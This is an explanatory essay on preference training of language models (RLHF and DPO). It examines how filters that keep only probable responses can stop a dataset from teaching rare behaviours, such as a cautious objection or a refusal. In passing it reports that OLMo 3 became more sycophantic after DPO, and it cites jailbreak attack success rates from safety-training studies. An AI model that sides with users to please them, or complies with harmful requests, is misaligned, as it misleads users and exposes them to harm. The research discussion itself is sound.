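# How Filtering Responses by Likelihood Limits the Values a Preference Dataset Can Teach

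## How comparisons between responses teach a model values

Preference learning adjusts a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. People or other models judge which of two or more responses to the same prompt is best. Training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones. Developers use this method to teach qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tact or caution.

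The best-known way to train a model on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which came to wide attention with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. It is now one of several stages that follow initial training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; preference fine-tuning, which uses comparisons; and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

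A preference dataset contains judgements only about the responses included in its comparisons. Many developers include only responses to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability, so a rare response can be left out even if people would have preferred it. How much this matters depends on how training uses the comparisons.

### One prompt, from candidates to labels

Suppose an engineer at a water utility asks a model for a script to silence a chlorine alarm that keeps going off at night. Ninety-nine out of a hundred responses supply the script. The other objects that the alarm may be signalling a real fault, and that someone should check the water before switching the alarm off. (The example and its numbers are fictional.) Complying and objecting are two behaviours. A behaviour is a class of responses that do the same thing, whatever their wording.

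The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. Preference learning usually starts from a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning. Engineers keep a frozen copy of that model as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to measure how far training has moved the original. On the alarm prompt, the reference policy puts 99 percent of its probability on complying and 1 percent on objecting.

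The pipeline begins with candidate responses to compare. In the standard recipe, described by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the reference policy generates two responses to each prompt. *From SFT to RL* (2026), a study of models that look for security flaws in code, sampled eight responses per query from the fine-tuned model to keep the data close to what the policy produces in later training. Responses are on-policy if they come from the model being trained and off-policy otherwise.

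Some developers mix the two or rely mostly on other models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the preference data behind OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The data consists of 125,000 pairs built with a heuristic, another 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 picked the winning and losing responses from a pool of 23 open-source models, and 10,000 from longer conversations. Another model in such a pool could produce an objection to silencing the alarm even if the policy almost never does.

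Annotators see only some of the responses a model generates. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats human labels as the bottleneck, and its method generates many responses before choosing the most informative pairs for labelling. Other pipelines discard responses that are improbable under the policy.

An annotator or a judge model then compares the remaining responses. Each preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labeled as chosen and the other as rejected. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked each labeler to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. They used these rankings to train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training ChatGPT largely copied.

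The labels depend on who gives them and what instructions they follow. About 40 contractors labelled the InstructGPT data, and they agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. The researchers asked them to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Under the training instructions, a labeler might well have marked the plain script as the better answer to the alarm request. A cautious answer can therefore lose even when it is included in the comparison.

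### From labels to rewards

A label gives only an order, and training needs numbers. The reward $r(x, y)$ is a score for how good response $y$ is as an answer to prompt $x$. Nobody observes it directly. Preference learning infers it from the labels, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one response to another a logistic function of their difference in reward:

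$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to". Equal rewards give a probability of one half. If the reward for objecting is two points higher than the reward for complying, annotators choose the objection about 88 percent of the time.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only relative to another response's reward. The formula also assumes one scale for everybody. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this treats conflicting judgements as noise around a shared truth.

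In classic RLHF, a separate reward model learns the scores. It is typically a language model with an added output that returns a single number. Its parameters $\phi$ are chosen to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The loss is small when the reward model scores chosen responses well above rejected ones.

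### From rewards to a new policy

The policy could now simply seek the highest score. The reward model is only an estimate, however, and it is least reliable on text unlike its training data. RLHF therefore adds a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

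The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drift, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. (Notation varies: Halpern and colleagues write $\beta^{-1}$ in the same place, so their larger $\beta$ permits more drift.)

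This problem has an exact solution for any reward function $r$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference probability of each response by the exponential of that response's reward divided by $\beta$. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all responses to the prompt, makes the probabilities add up to one.

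In the alarm example, suppose every objection has a reward two points higher than every compliant answer. The odds of objecting start at 1 to 99, and training to the optimum multiplies them by $e^{2/\beta}$. The model would then object about 7 percent of the time with $\beta = 1$, 36 percent with $\beta = 0.5$, and 97 percent with $\beta = 0.25$. So a behaviour that starts out rare can become the usual one, but the increase comes entirely from the difference in reward. If the reward model scored both behaviours equally, objections would stay at 1 percent for every value of $\beta$.

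Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. According to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), it has become the most widely adopted approach to preference-based alignment because it is simple and efficient. Rafailov and colleagues obtained it by solving the optimal-policy formula for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

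The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only that difference. Now let the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, take the place of $\pi^*$, and write $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response. The DPO loss is then

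$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

A value of $\rho_\theta$ above one means the response has become more probable since training began. The loss falls when the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly get more weight in each update.

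### What it means to teach a value

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a model's response to a subjective question. They judge this from what the model writes and make no claim about its inner workings. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, turn this idea into a measurement by defining a model's value on a topic, such as immigration, as the average share of its answers that support, oppose or stay neutral.

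Teaching a value, in this behavioural sense, means changing how often a model shows one behaviour rather than another, on prompts where people disagree or where safety is at stake. For a behaviour $B$, the quantity that changes is the total probability of all the responses that belong to it:

$$\pi(B \mid x) = \sum_{y \in B} \pi(y \mid x)$$

If one model objects to the alarm request 40 percent of the time and another objects 1 percent of the time, they have different values in this sense, even if both can explain why chlorine alarms matter.

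Open resistance to users is uncommon. Huang and colleagues studied 308,210 subjective conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from February 2025 and found strong resistance, meaning refusal or the active promotion of opposing values, in 3.0 percent of them. That average includes many harmless requests and some that the model nearly always refuses, so it is not the chance of an objection to any particular prompt.

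Training on comparisons does not always change a model's values much. Bhatia and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on two popular preference datasets and found that the models largely kept their stances from supervised fine-tuning. They attribute this to the pairs, whose chosen and rejected responses mostly took similar stances and differed in tone or length. They then built pairs for 9,453 prompts in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. On immigration, DPO with these pairs raised the share of supportive answers by 0.53 when the labels favoured support. When the labels favoured opposition, which the starting model rarely expressed, the model moved only partway toward it.

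Production models provide similar evidence. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, the results on safety tests were remarkably close to those of the released models. The team does not extend this finding to other model families, and results from OLMo 3 suggest caution in doing so. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement, or siding with users to please them, more than doubled after DPO. Preference training can therefore change a behaviour a great deal, and whether it does depends in large part on what the preference pairs contain.

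### What a label leaves open

During preference training, the model receives only the prompt and the two responses in the pair, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes. A label on two versions of the alarm script may show that annotators like the shorter one, but not whether they would have preferred the objection to either version.

Training can still change the probability of the objection, because all responses share the same model parameters. A reward model will return a score even for an objection absent from its training data. Halpern and colleagues stress that the data cover only a sparse set of comparisons, so the learned reward has to generalise to unseen responses. It may do so well, for instance if objections won comparisons on similar prompts, but the score is still an extrapolation that no label on this prompt can correct.

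Sampling alone makes such gaps common. If the reference policy objects in one of every hundred answers and generates eight candidates for a prompt, all eight comply about 92 percent of the time. Every comparison for that prompt is then between two scripts. Across thousands of similar prompts, a few objections would still appear unless a later step discarded them for being improbable.

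## Filters that keep only probable responses, and the evidence for them

A likelihood filter keeps a candidate response only if the policy gives it a high enough probability. Engineers use such filters mainly on preference data from other models, to pick out the pairs that their own model might have written. Few studies have tested these filters directly, and most of the evidence for them comes from experiments with on-policy data, which a filter can only approximate.

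### What the filter measures

The usual measure is perplexity. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives each token a probability that depends on the text before it. For a response $y$ with $|y|$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Long responses nearly always have a lower total probability than short ones, but averaging over tokens makes it possible to use one threshold for both.

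Sampling settings can also act as a filter. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four candidate responses per prompt with top-p set to 0.95. At each step, this setting limits the model to the smallest set of most probable next tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95 percent. Suppose every objection to silencing the chlorine alarm begins with a token that has a 1 percent probability, and more probable tokens already add up to at least 95 percent. The model could then never produce an objection, however many responses it generated. An objection that began like a compliant answer could still be sampled.

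Other common filters ignore how probable a response is:

- A quality filter uses a judge's score. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), which proposes small safety updates for existing models, discards a pair if even the preferred response fails a safety threshold.
- A reward-gap filter requires the two scores to be far apart. *Patching LLM Like Software* also sets a minimum gap, and the LLM-jp-4 developers paired the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest-scoring one.
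- A difficulty filter selects pairs by how hard the model finds it to rank them correctly.

A quality filter would keep an objection that the judge rated highly, however improbable it was, while a likelihood filter could discard it before anyone had scored it. A likelihood filter can also remove useful bad examples. *DharmaOCR* (2026), on small models that transcribe documents, describes a filter that discards pairs of two poor responses but deliberately keeps degenerate text as the rejected response, so that training pushes the model away from it. A perplexity cap would drop any such example to which the model assigned a low probability.

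### A threshold taken from the model's own answers

The clearest recipe comes from Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*. Their team at SaluteDevices in Moscow kept producing new versions of its fine-tuned model, and paying people to label fresh responses from every version was too expensive. They looked for a way to reuse old preference data. For a model with 7 billion parameters, they did the following:

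1. They generated responses to a set of requests for each of ten task types, such as summarising or open questions, and calculated the perplexity of each response. The 95th percentile for a task type became its threshold.
2. They merged their own preference data with Nectar, a large public dataset, and calculated the perplexity of every response under the same model.
3. They kept a pair only if both responses fell below the threshold for that task type.
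4. They balanced the result so that no task type had more than twice as many pairs as another.

About 380,000 pairs remained. The rationale was that the model could itself have produced any response below the threshold. The threshold was set at the 95th percentile rather than the maximum so that a few extreme outputs would not determine it. It therefore excludes one in twenty of the model's own responses and, because both responses in a pair must pass, up to one in ten of its own pairs.

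They then ran DPO on three datasets and compared each trained model with the starting model, side by side.

| Training data | Pairs | Passes through the data | Learning rate | Result against the starting model | Task types that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | about 200,000 | 1 | $10^{-7}$ | 57 to 43 | some |
| Filtered by perplexity | about 380,000 | 2 | $10^{-8}$ | 64 to 36 | 2 of 10, slightly |
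| On-policy only | about 11,000 | 6 | $10^{-7}$ | 64 to 36 | none |

Training on the filtered data gave better results than training on the unfiltered data, but the filter may not be the reason. Only the filtered set drew on Nectar, which gave it nearly twice as many pairs and a wider range of sources. The learning rate and the number of passes over the data also differed. A fair test would have compared the filtered pairs with 380,000 random pairs from the same merged collection, using the same training settings.

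The on-policy result is more striking because it took about a thirty-fifth as many pairs to reach the same score. But being probable under the policy was one of several advantages those pairs had. Their labels were also cleaner, since three assessors judged each pair and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed. The researchers had also picked the two most different responses to each request.

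### Correcting a rare fault with filtered pairs

Kutalev and Markoff also used the perplexity filter on data meant to correct repetition in their models. The models sometimes repeated a passage many times, and in the worst cases continued until they reached the length limit. The researchers assembled about 40,000 pairs of the models' responses, each with a clean response marked as chosen and a repetitive one marked as rejected. The filter cut these to about 7,000 pairs.

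DPO on the 7,000 pairs reduced endless loops from 2.19 percent of responses to 0.42 percent, and other repetitions from 11.7 percent to 3.55 percent. The test used requests known to provoke repetition, so the rates in ordinary use were probably lower. Training a larger model, with 29 billion parameters, on about 6,000 filtered pairs reduced its loops from 9.41 percent to 2.42 percent.

Training on likelihood-filtered data can therefore still change a behaviour found in 2 percent of responses. In this case, though, the researchers had deliberately collected examples of the behaviour, and enough of them passed the filter. Loops may pass more often than most rare faults, because a passage becomes easy to predict once it has repeated a few times.

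The fault was also in the rejected responses, and the chosen responses were ordinary text that the model already wrote most of the time. In the chlorine alarm case, by contrast, the rare response is the one that training should encourage. The researchers also didn't train on all 40,000 pairs for comparison, so although the filtered data was sufficient, it may not have been better than the full set.

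### Filtering on the difference in probability

A newer filter uses the gap between the two responses as well as each response on its own. In *P2-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop models that answer questions about images from describing things that are not there. The model generated both responses in each pair. In one type of pair, it wrote the preferred response with the help of an enlarged crop of the relevant area, and the rejected response with that area partly erased. In the other type, it wrote the rejected response from an image with added noise.

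The filter kept a pair if both responses had a perplexity below 2.50 and if the log-probability margin fell within the central 95 percent of all margins. The margin is

$$M = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

and the limits were −0.174 and 0.208. The published averages fit a margin calculated per token. On that reading, a pair survived if the rejected response's perplexity was between 0.84 and 1.23 times that of the chosen one.

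The two rules together removed 287 pairs, and the margin accounted for nearly all of them. In 99.9 percent of the 5,733 pairs, neither response had a perplexity above 2.48, so the cap can have removed at most about six.

The lower limit on the margin matters most for teaching rare behaviours, because it discards pairs in which the chosen response is much less probable than the rejected one. These include pairs in which a rare response is chosen because it is better than the usual one.

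Most of the pairs that the filter discarded in this dataset were invalid. Zhang and colleagues used another model, Qwen3-Max, to compare the responses with good and bad answers written by people. By this check, 510 of the 5,733 pairs, or 9 percent, were invalid because the supposed winner was poor or was worse than the loser. The filter removed 287 pairs, of which 236, or 82 percent, were invalid and 51 were sound. It left 274 invalid pairs in place. The researchers did not train a model without the filter, so its effect on the final model is unknown.

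### Why familiar text may train better

The best argument for likelihood filters is that a reward model trained on other models' text may score the policy's responses badly. Kutalev and Markoff trained a reward model on responses from ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4, Llama, Mistral and others. On pairs of responses from their own model, it agreed with human assessors 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

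A breakdown by task suggests that the reward model had mostly learned to favour longer responses. When the assessors preferred the shorter of two responses, the reward model did worse than chance on seven of the ten task types. Keeping only pairs that resemble the policy's own output would train the reward model on the kind of text it has to score, but would leave it least reliable on the responses the filter removed.

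Improbable text can upset DPO in another way. The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so halving the rejected response's probability lowers the loss exactly as much as doubling the chosen one's. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, express the consequence as a ratio of gradients:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} / \partial \pi^-}{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} / \partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

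Here $\pi^+$ is the policy's probability for the chosen response and $\pi^-$ its probability for the rejected one. If these are 0.3 and 0.003, the loss is a hundred times more sensitive to a small change in the rejected response's probability than to the same change in the chosen one's. Training then mainly lowers the rejected response's probability. The chosen response can become less probable too, because the two often share many words. Because probabilities sum to one, the lost probability moves to responses outside the dataset. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports this shift in a real language model.

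Off-policy rejected responses start out improbable, so the trouble should appear sooner with them. Yan and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with two Baichuan2 models. For the on-policy pairs, each model wrote eight solutions per problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. For the off-policy pairs, the chosen response was the dataset's standard solution, and the rejected one came from Qwen1.5-7B, an older and weaker model.

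GPT-4 then graded the models' answers. Before training on the pairs, the 13-billion-parameter model got full marks on 32.2 percent of its answers. On-policy pairs raised this to 37.1 percent, and off-policy pairs lowered it to 26.8 percent. The 33-billion-parameter model started at 44.5 percent and improved with both kinds of pair, to 47.5 percent with on-policy pairs and 46.6 percent with off-policy ones. The advantage of on-policy pairs was therefore 10.3 percentage points in the smaller model but only 0.9 in the larger. The two kinds of pair also differed in style and quality, so probability may not explain the whole difference even in the smaller model.

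Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim, that DPO cannot learn a response outside the reference policy's range. This follows from the optimal-policy formula if the reference probability is exactly zero, because zero times any reward term is still zero. But language models give almost every response some probability, however small.

When training starts, the signal has its normal strength even for very improbable chosen responses, because the trained and reference policies are identical and the ratio of their probabilities is one for every response. This contradicts their other argument, that the signal vanishes for such responses because dividing by a tiny reference probability makes the implied reward enormous. The practical difficulty is instability, and discarding pairs is only one way to limit it. WPO, for example, keeps every pair and weights it by its probability.

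### Safety training on a model's own responses

On-policy data has also done well in safety training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on pairs from different sources, using the same 10,000 safety-related prompts each time. They then tested the models on 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks for three of the six models.

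| Source of the responses in each pair | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the model itself | 16 | 3 | 29 |
| Both from a pool of eleven models | 30 | 5 | 39 |
| Both from the original human-labelled dataset | 27 | 25 | 41 |
| Chosen from GPT-4o, rejected from the model itself | 56 | 52 | 66 |

The models' own responses gave the lowest rate for all six models, and scores on general benchmarks barely differed between sources. The extra variety of outside responses therefore did not improve safety on this measure.

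The human-labelled pairs were also off-policy, since other models had written both responses, yet they led to far fewer successful attacks than pairs in which GPT-4o had written only one response. Being off-policy was therefore not the main problem. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of the mixed pairs to a shortcut. A simple classifier could tell GPT-4o's responses from the trained model's almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps. The model seems to have learned to recognise a writer's style, which taught it little about safety.

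The researchers tried to remove the shortcut from another set of mixed pairs, in which the chosen responses came from the human-labelled dataset. Matching the chosen and rejected responses for length lowered the attack success rate only from 51 to 49 percent, and cleaning up the format or matching for relevance raised it slightly. A likelihood filter might remove some of these pairs, because a stronger model's wording can be unfamiliar to a smaller one, but the study did not test this.

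A cruder measure in the same study, which counts an attack as successful unless the reply contains a stock refusal phrase, gives a different ranking. By this measure, training on pairs from the pool of eleven models worked at least as well as training on the model's own responses in all six cases. For Mistral 7B v0.3, the attack success rate was 12 percent with the pool and 68 percent with the model's own responses. Models trained on their own responses were less likely to write something harmful, but many of their safe replies contained no recognisable refusal. A developer who wanted explicit refusals might have preferred the pool.

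All six models had already had supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 safety examples, so safe replies were probably common among their candidates. The advantage of on-policy data may not extend to a behaviour the model hardly ever produces.

### When outside responses or more data worked better

The value of on-policy data depends on the model. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared on-policy responses with those from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from many models. They used the same automatic judge to label both kinds of pair, then measured how often each trained model beat a set of reference answers, correcting for length.

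Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned for conversation, rose from 24.6 to 34.0 percent when trained on its own responses and to 27.7 percent when trained on outside ones. Zephyr, which had just been through supervised fine-tuning, gained more from outside responses, rising from 8.1 to 20.8 percent with them and to 13.7 percent with its own. The small model Phi-2 got slightly worse when trained on its own output.

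A second round of training on Zephyr helps to explain the difference. After a first round on outside responses, training on its own responses took it to 33.3 percent, compared with 23.8 percent for more outside data. Sun and colleagues conclude that alignment has an early stage that requires varied responses and a later stage that requires good ones. If so, a strict likelihood filter would do the most harm early on, when the model's own responses vary little.

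The quality of the chosen responses may matter more than either their source or the size of the gap. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive what DPO converges to if the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

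DPO raises the probability of a response according to how much more often it appears among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. A response twice as common on the chosen side gets four times the weight when $\beta = 0.5$ and about a thousand times the weight when $\beta = 0.1$. Under idealised assumptions, DPO provably gives no signal toward a response absent from the comparisons. A filter that removes excellent but improbable responses from the chosen side therefore removes training signal that better rejected responses cannot replace.

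Their experiments support the same conclusion. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback pairs and used a reward model to sort the responses by quality. Raising the quality of the chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points to the win rate when the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses was held roughly constant. Widening the gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses stayed the same.

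On-policy data, which the model is already likely to produce, helped most when the chosen responses were good and did not make up for poor ones. Making 10 percent of the data on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5 to 39.4 percent with good chosen responses, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 percent with poor ones. Doubling the on-policy share to 20 percent brought no further gain.

Using more data can work better than filtering. In *LIONs*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on sets of 10,000 preference pairs, each chosen by a different filter from a mixed pool of 264,000. Training on a random sample of 100,000 pairs gave better results than training on any filtered set. Only one filter, which combined score gap and high ratings, kept up with 10,000 random pairs on both benchmarks.

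Those filters selected for length, quality, variety or score gap, and none used likelihood. Yu and colleagues suggest that properties of the data alone may be a poor guide for choosing data, and that the best data may depend on the model. A likelihood filter depends on the model, so it could do better than the filters they tried, but it would still have to beat a larger random sample.

In the same study, the model scored 12.7 on a test of difficult chat requests after training on 10,000 random pairs. Another 10,000 pairs, built from the model's own responses (on-policy pairs), raised the score to 14.6, close to the 14.9 it reached with 100,000 random pairs. On a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, the on-policy pairs made no difference, while the larger random sample improved the scores slightly.

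## Improbable wording, improbable responses and rare behaviours

A cap on perplexity, such as the 95th-percentile threshold that Kutalev and Markoff used, removes responses with unfamiliar wording but not necessarily those that show rare behaviour. A refusal that a model almost never gives can stay under the cap if its wording is familiar, while an ordinary answer in an unfamiliar dialect can exceed it. "Likelihood" can refer to the probability of the wording, the probability of the response or the frequency of the behaviour, and a response may score high on one and low on another.

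### Three meanings of likelihood

The probabilities of long texts are tiny, so they are easier to express as surprisal, measured in nats. An event with probability $p$ has a surprisal of $-\log p$ nats. A token with a probability of 61 percent has a surprisal of 0.5 nats, and an event that happens once in about 8,100 tries has a surprisal of 9 nats.

- The average cost per token is $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ divided by the number of tokens. Perplexity is its exponential, and it measures how familiar the wording is.
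- The total cost of a response is $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$. It measures how probable that exact text is.
- The probability of a behaviour, $\pi(B \mid x)$, is the sum over every response that does the same thing.

A response's total negative log-probability depends mainly on its length. At 0.5 nats per token, a 200-token response totals 100 nats, a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. Zhang and colleagues define a response as on-policy if the reference policy gives it a probability above a small constant. Taken literally, this definition would exclude every typical answer of this length for almost any choice of constant. Their filter instead used perplexity, which averages over tokens and so avoids this problem.

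Another limitation of perplexity is that one surprising decision near the start of a long sampled answer has little effect on it. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that as a text sampled from a model gets longer, its average surprisal per token (the logarithm of its perplexity) approaches the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions. Surprisal is the negative log-probability of a token, and entropy is its expected value, which is high when many continuations are plausible. The perplexity of a long sampled answer therefore mostly reflects how open the model's choices were throughout. The theorem covers only text that the model itself sampled. Text from other sources can have a much higher perplexity, so a filter can pick it out.

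The probability of a single response doesn't show how probable a behaviour is, because many wordings can express the same behaviour. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem for short answers. "Computer" and "PC" compete for the same probability, so a correct answer can rank too low. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition cannot change the model's choice if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap in probability between the top two listed answers. That condition can hold for a multiple-choice question, but in free text nearly all the probability belongs to unlisted responses.

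Suppose a model gives one stock refusal 20 percent of the time and otherwise gives one of 10,000 different helpful answers, all equally likely. The refusal is then 2,500 times more probable than any single helpful answer, even though the model helps four times out of five.

The direct way to estimate the probability of a behaviour is to sample many responses and count how often it appears. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this probability the elicitation probability of a query. In one experiment, they drew at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries, and 500 where the behaviour hardly appeared. Measuring perplexity takes far less computation because it needs only one pass of the model over each response.

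### A rare refusal with ordinary perplexity

Suppose, for illustration, that a model almost always fulfils a request, and that its answers are 200 tokens long with an average surprisal (negative log-probability) of 0.5 nats per token. Their perplexity is $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$. Suppose also that a refusal of the same length is equally predictable except for its opening, which has 9 nats more surprisal than the usual one. This raises the total from 100 to 109 nats and the average from 0.5 to 0.545, so the refusal's perplexity is $e^{0.545} \approx 1.72$. But the model produces that opening about 8,100 ($e^9$) times less often than the usual one.

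Normal variation would hide such a small rise. If the negative log-probability of individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1 nat, the average over 200 tokens varies by about 0.07 nats between responses, while the rare opening adds only 0.045 nats.

A shorter refusal with the same opening would have a higher perplexity. At 20 tokens, the average negative log-likelihood is 0.95 nats per token and the perplexity is 2.59. A perplexity cap can therefore keep a refusal that includes an explanation and drop a curt one, even though the model is equally unlikely to start either.

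The table compares these responses under three possible filters. It also includes a helpful answer in an unfamiliar dialect, in which every token has a surprisal of 1 nat.

| Response | Total cost (nats) | Perplexity | Perplexity at most 2 | Total cost at most 105 | Behaviour at least 1% probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, usual wording, 200 tokens | 100 | 1.65 | kept | kept | kept |
| Refusal, 200 tokens | 109 | 1.72 | kept | dropped | dropped |
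| Refusal, 20 tokens | 19 | 2.59 | dropped | kept | dropped |
| Helpful, unfamiliar dialect, 200 tokens | 200 | 2.72 | dropped | dropped | kept |

Experiments support the assumption that a refusal's low probability comes mostly from its opening words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time. They also tested the base version of the model, which had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests, but to only 2.1 percent when the researchers began its response with "I apologize, but I cannot". Once a refusal has started, the rest is likely even under a model without safety training. The size of the effect may differ on everyday requests where a refusal would be unusual.

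### A common behaviour in unfamiliar wording

Experiments have found effects similar to the one in the table's dialect row. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, using 17,479 tweets in African American English and their translations into Standard American English. It measured which version of a continuation each model assigned a higher probability. All six favoured the standard version even when the preceding text was in African American English. Grammar triggered the preference most strongly, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody".

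Larger models do not necessarily remove the gap. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced the Gopher models, reports higher perplexity on tweets from an African American-aligned collection than on tweets from a White-aligned one at every model size. Perplexity on both fell at about the same rate as the models grew. *Classist Tools* (2024) similarly found higher perplexity on dialogue from shows when the speakers were of lower social class.

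Filters can remove more text from some dialects and languages than from others. According to *Data Caricatures* (2025), 13 of 16 automated filters for pretraining text were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English. Some of those filters use perplexity, while others look for toxicity or poor quality. A filter can also treat a language as noise because it is scarce in the data. In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) added Chinese text to an English collection and applied a filter based on word frequency, designed as a substitute for perplexity that needs less compute. When the amount of Chinese text was 1 percent of the amount of English text, the filter classed nearly all the Chinese text as outliers. That share fell once the amount of Chinese text exceeded 20 percent.

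None of these experiments filtered preference pairs, but a perplexity cap on such pairs would use the same scores. The cap might sometimes match what users want. *Data Caricatures* cites a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English, while *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites another in which Black users wanted to choose when a model uses their dialect. If a filter removes the dialect before labelling, annotators can't express either preference.

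### Sampling is also a filter

A pipeline that applies no threshold still loses most rare behaviours, because it generates only a few candidates. If a behaviour has probability $p$ on a prompt, the chance that it appears at least once among $k$ candidates is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

For $p = 0.001$ and four candidates, this is 0.4 percent, so the behaviour would appear for about 40 of 10,000 prompts. If the pipeline chose two of the four candidates at random for labelling, only about 20 comparisons would include it. The refusal in the earlier example is rarer and would appear among the candidates for about five prompts. These figures are also illustrative.

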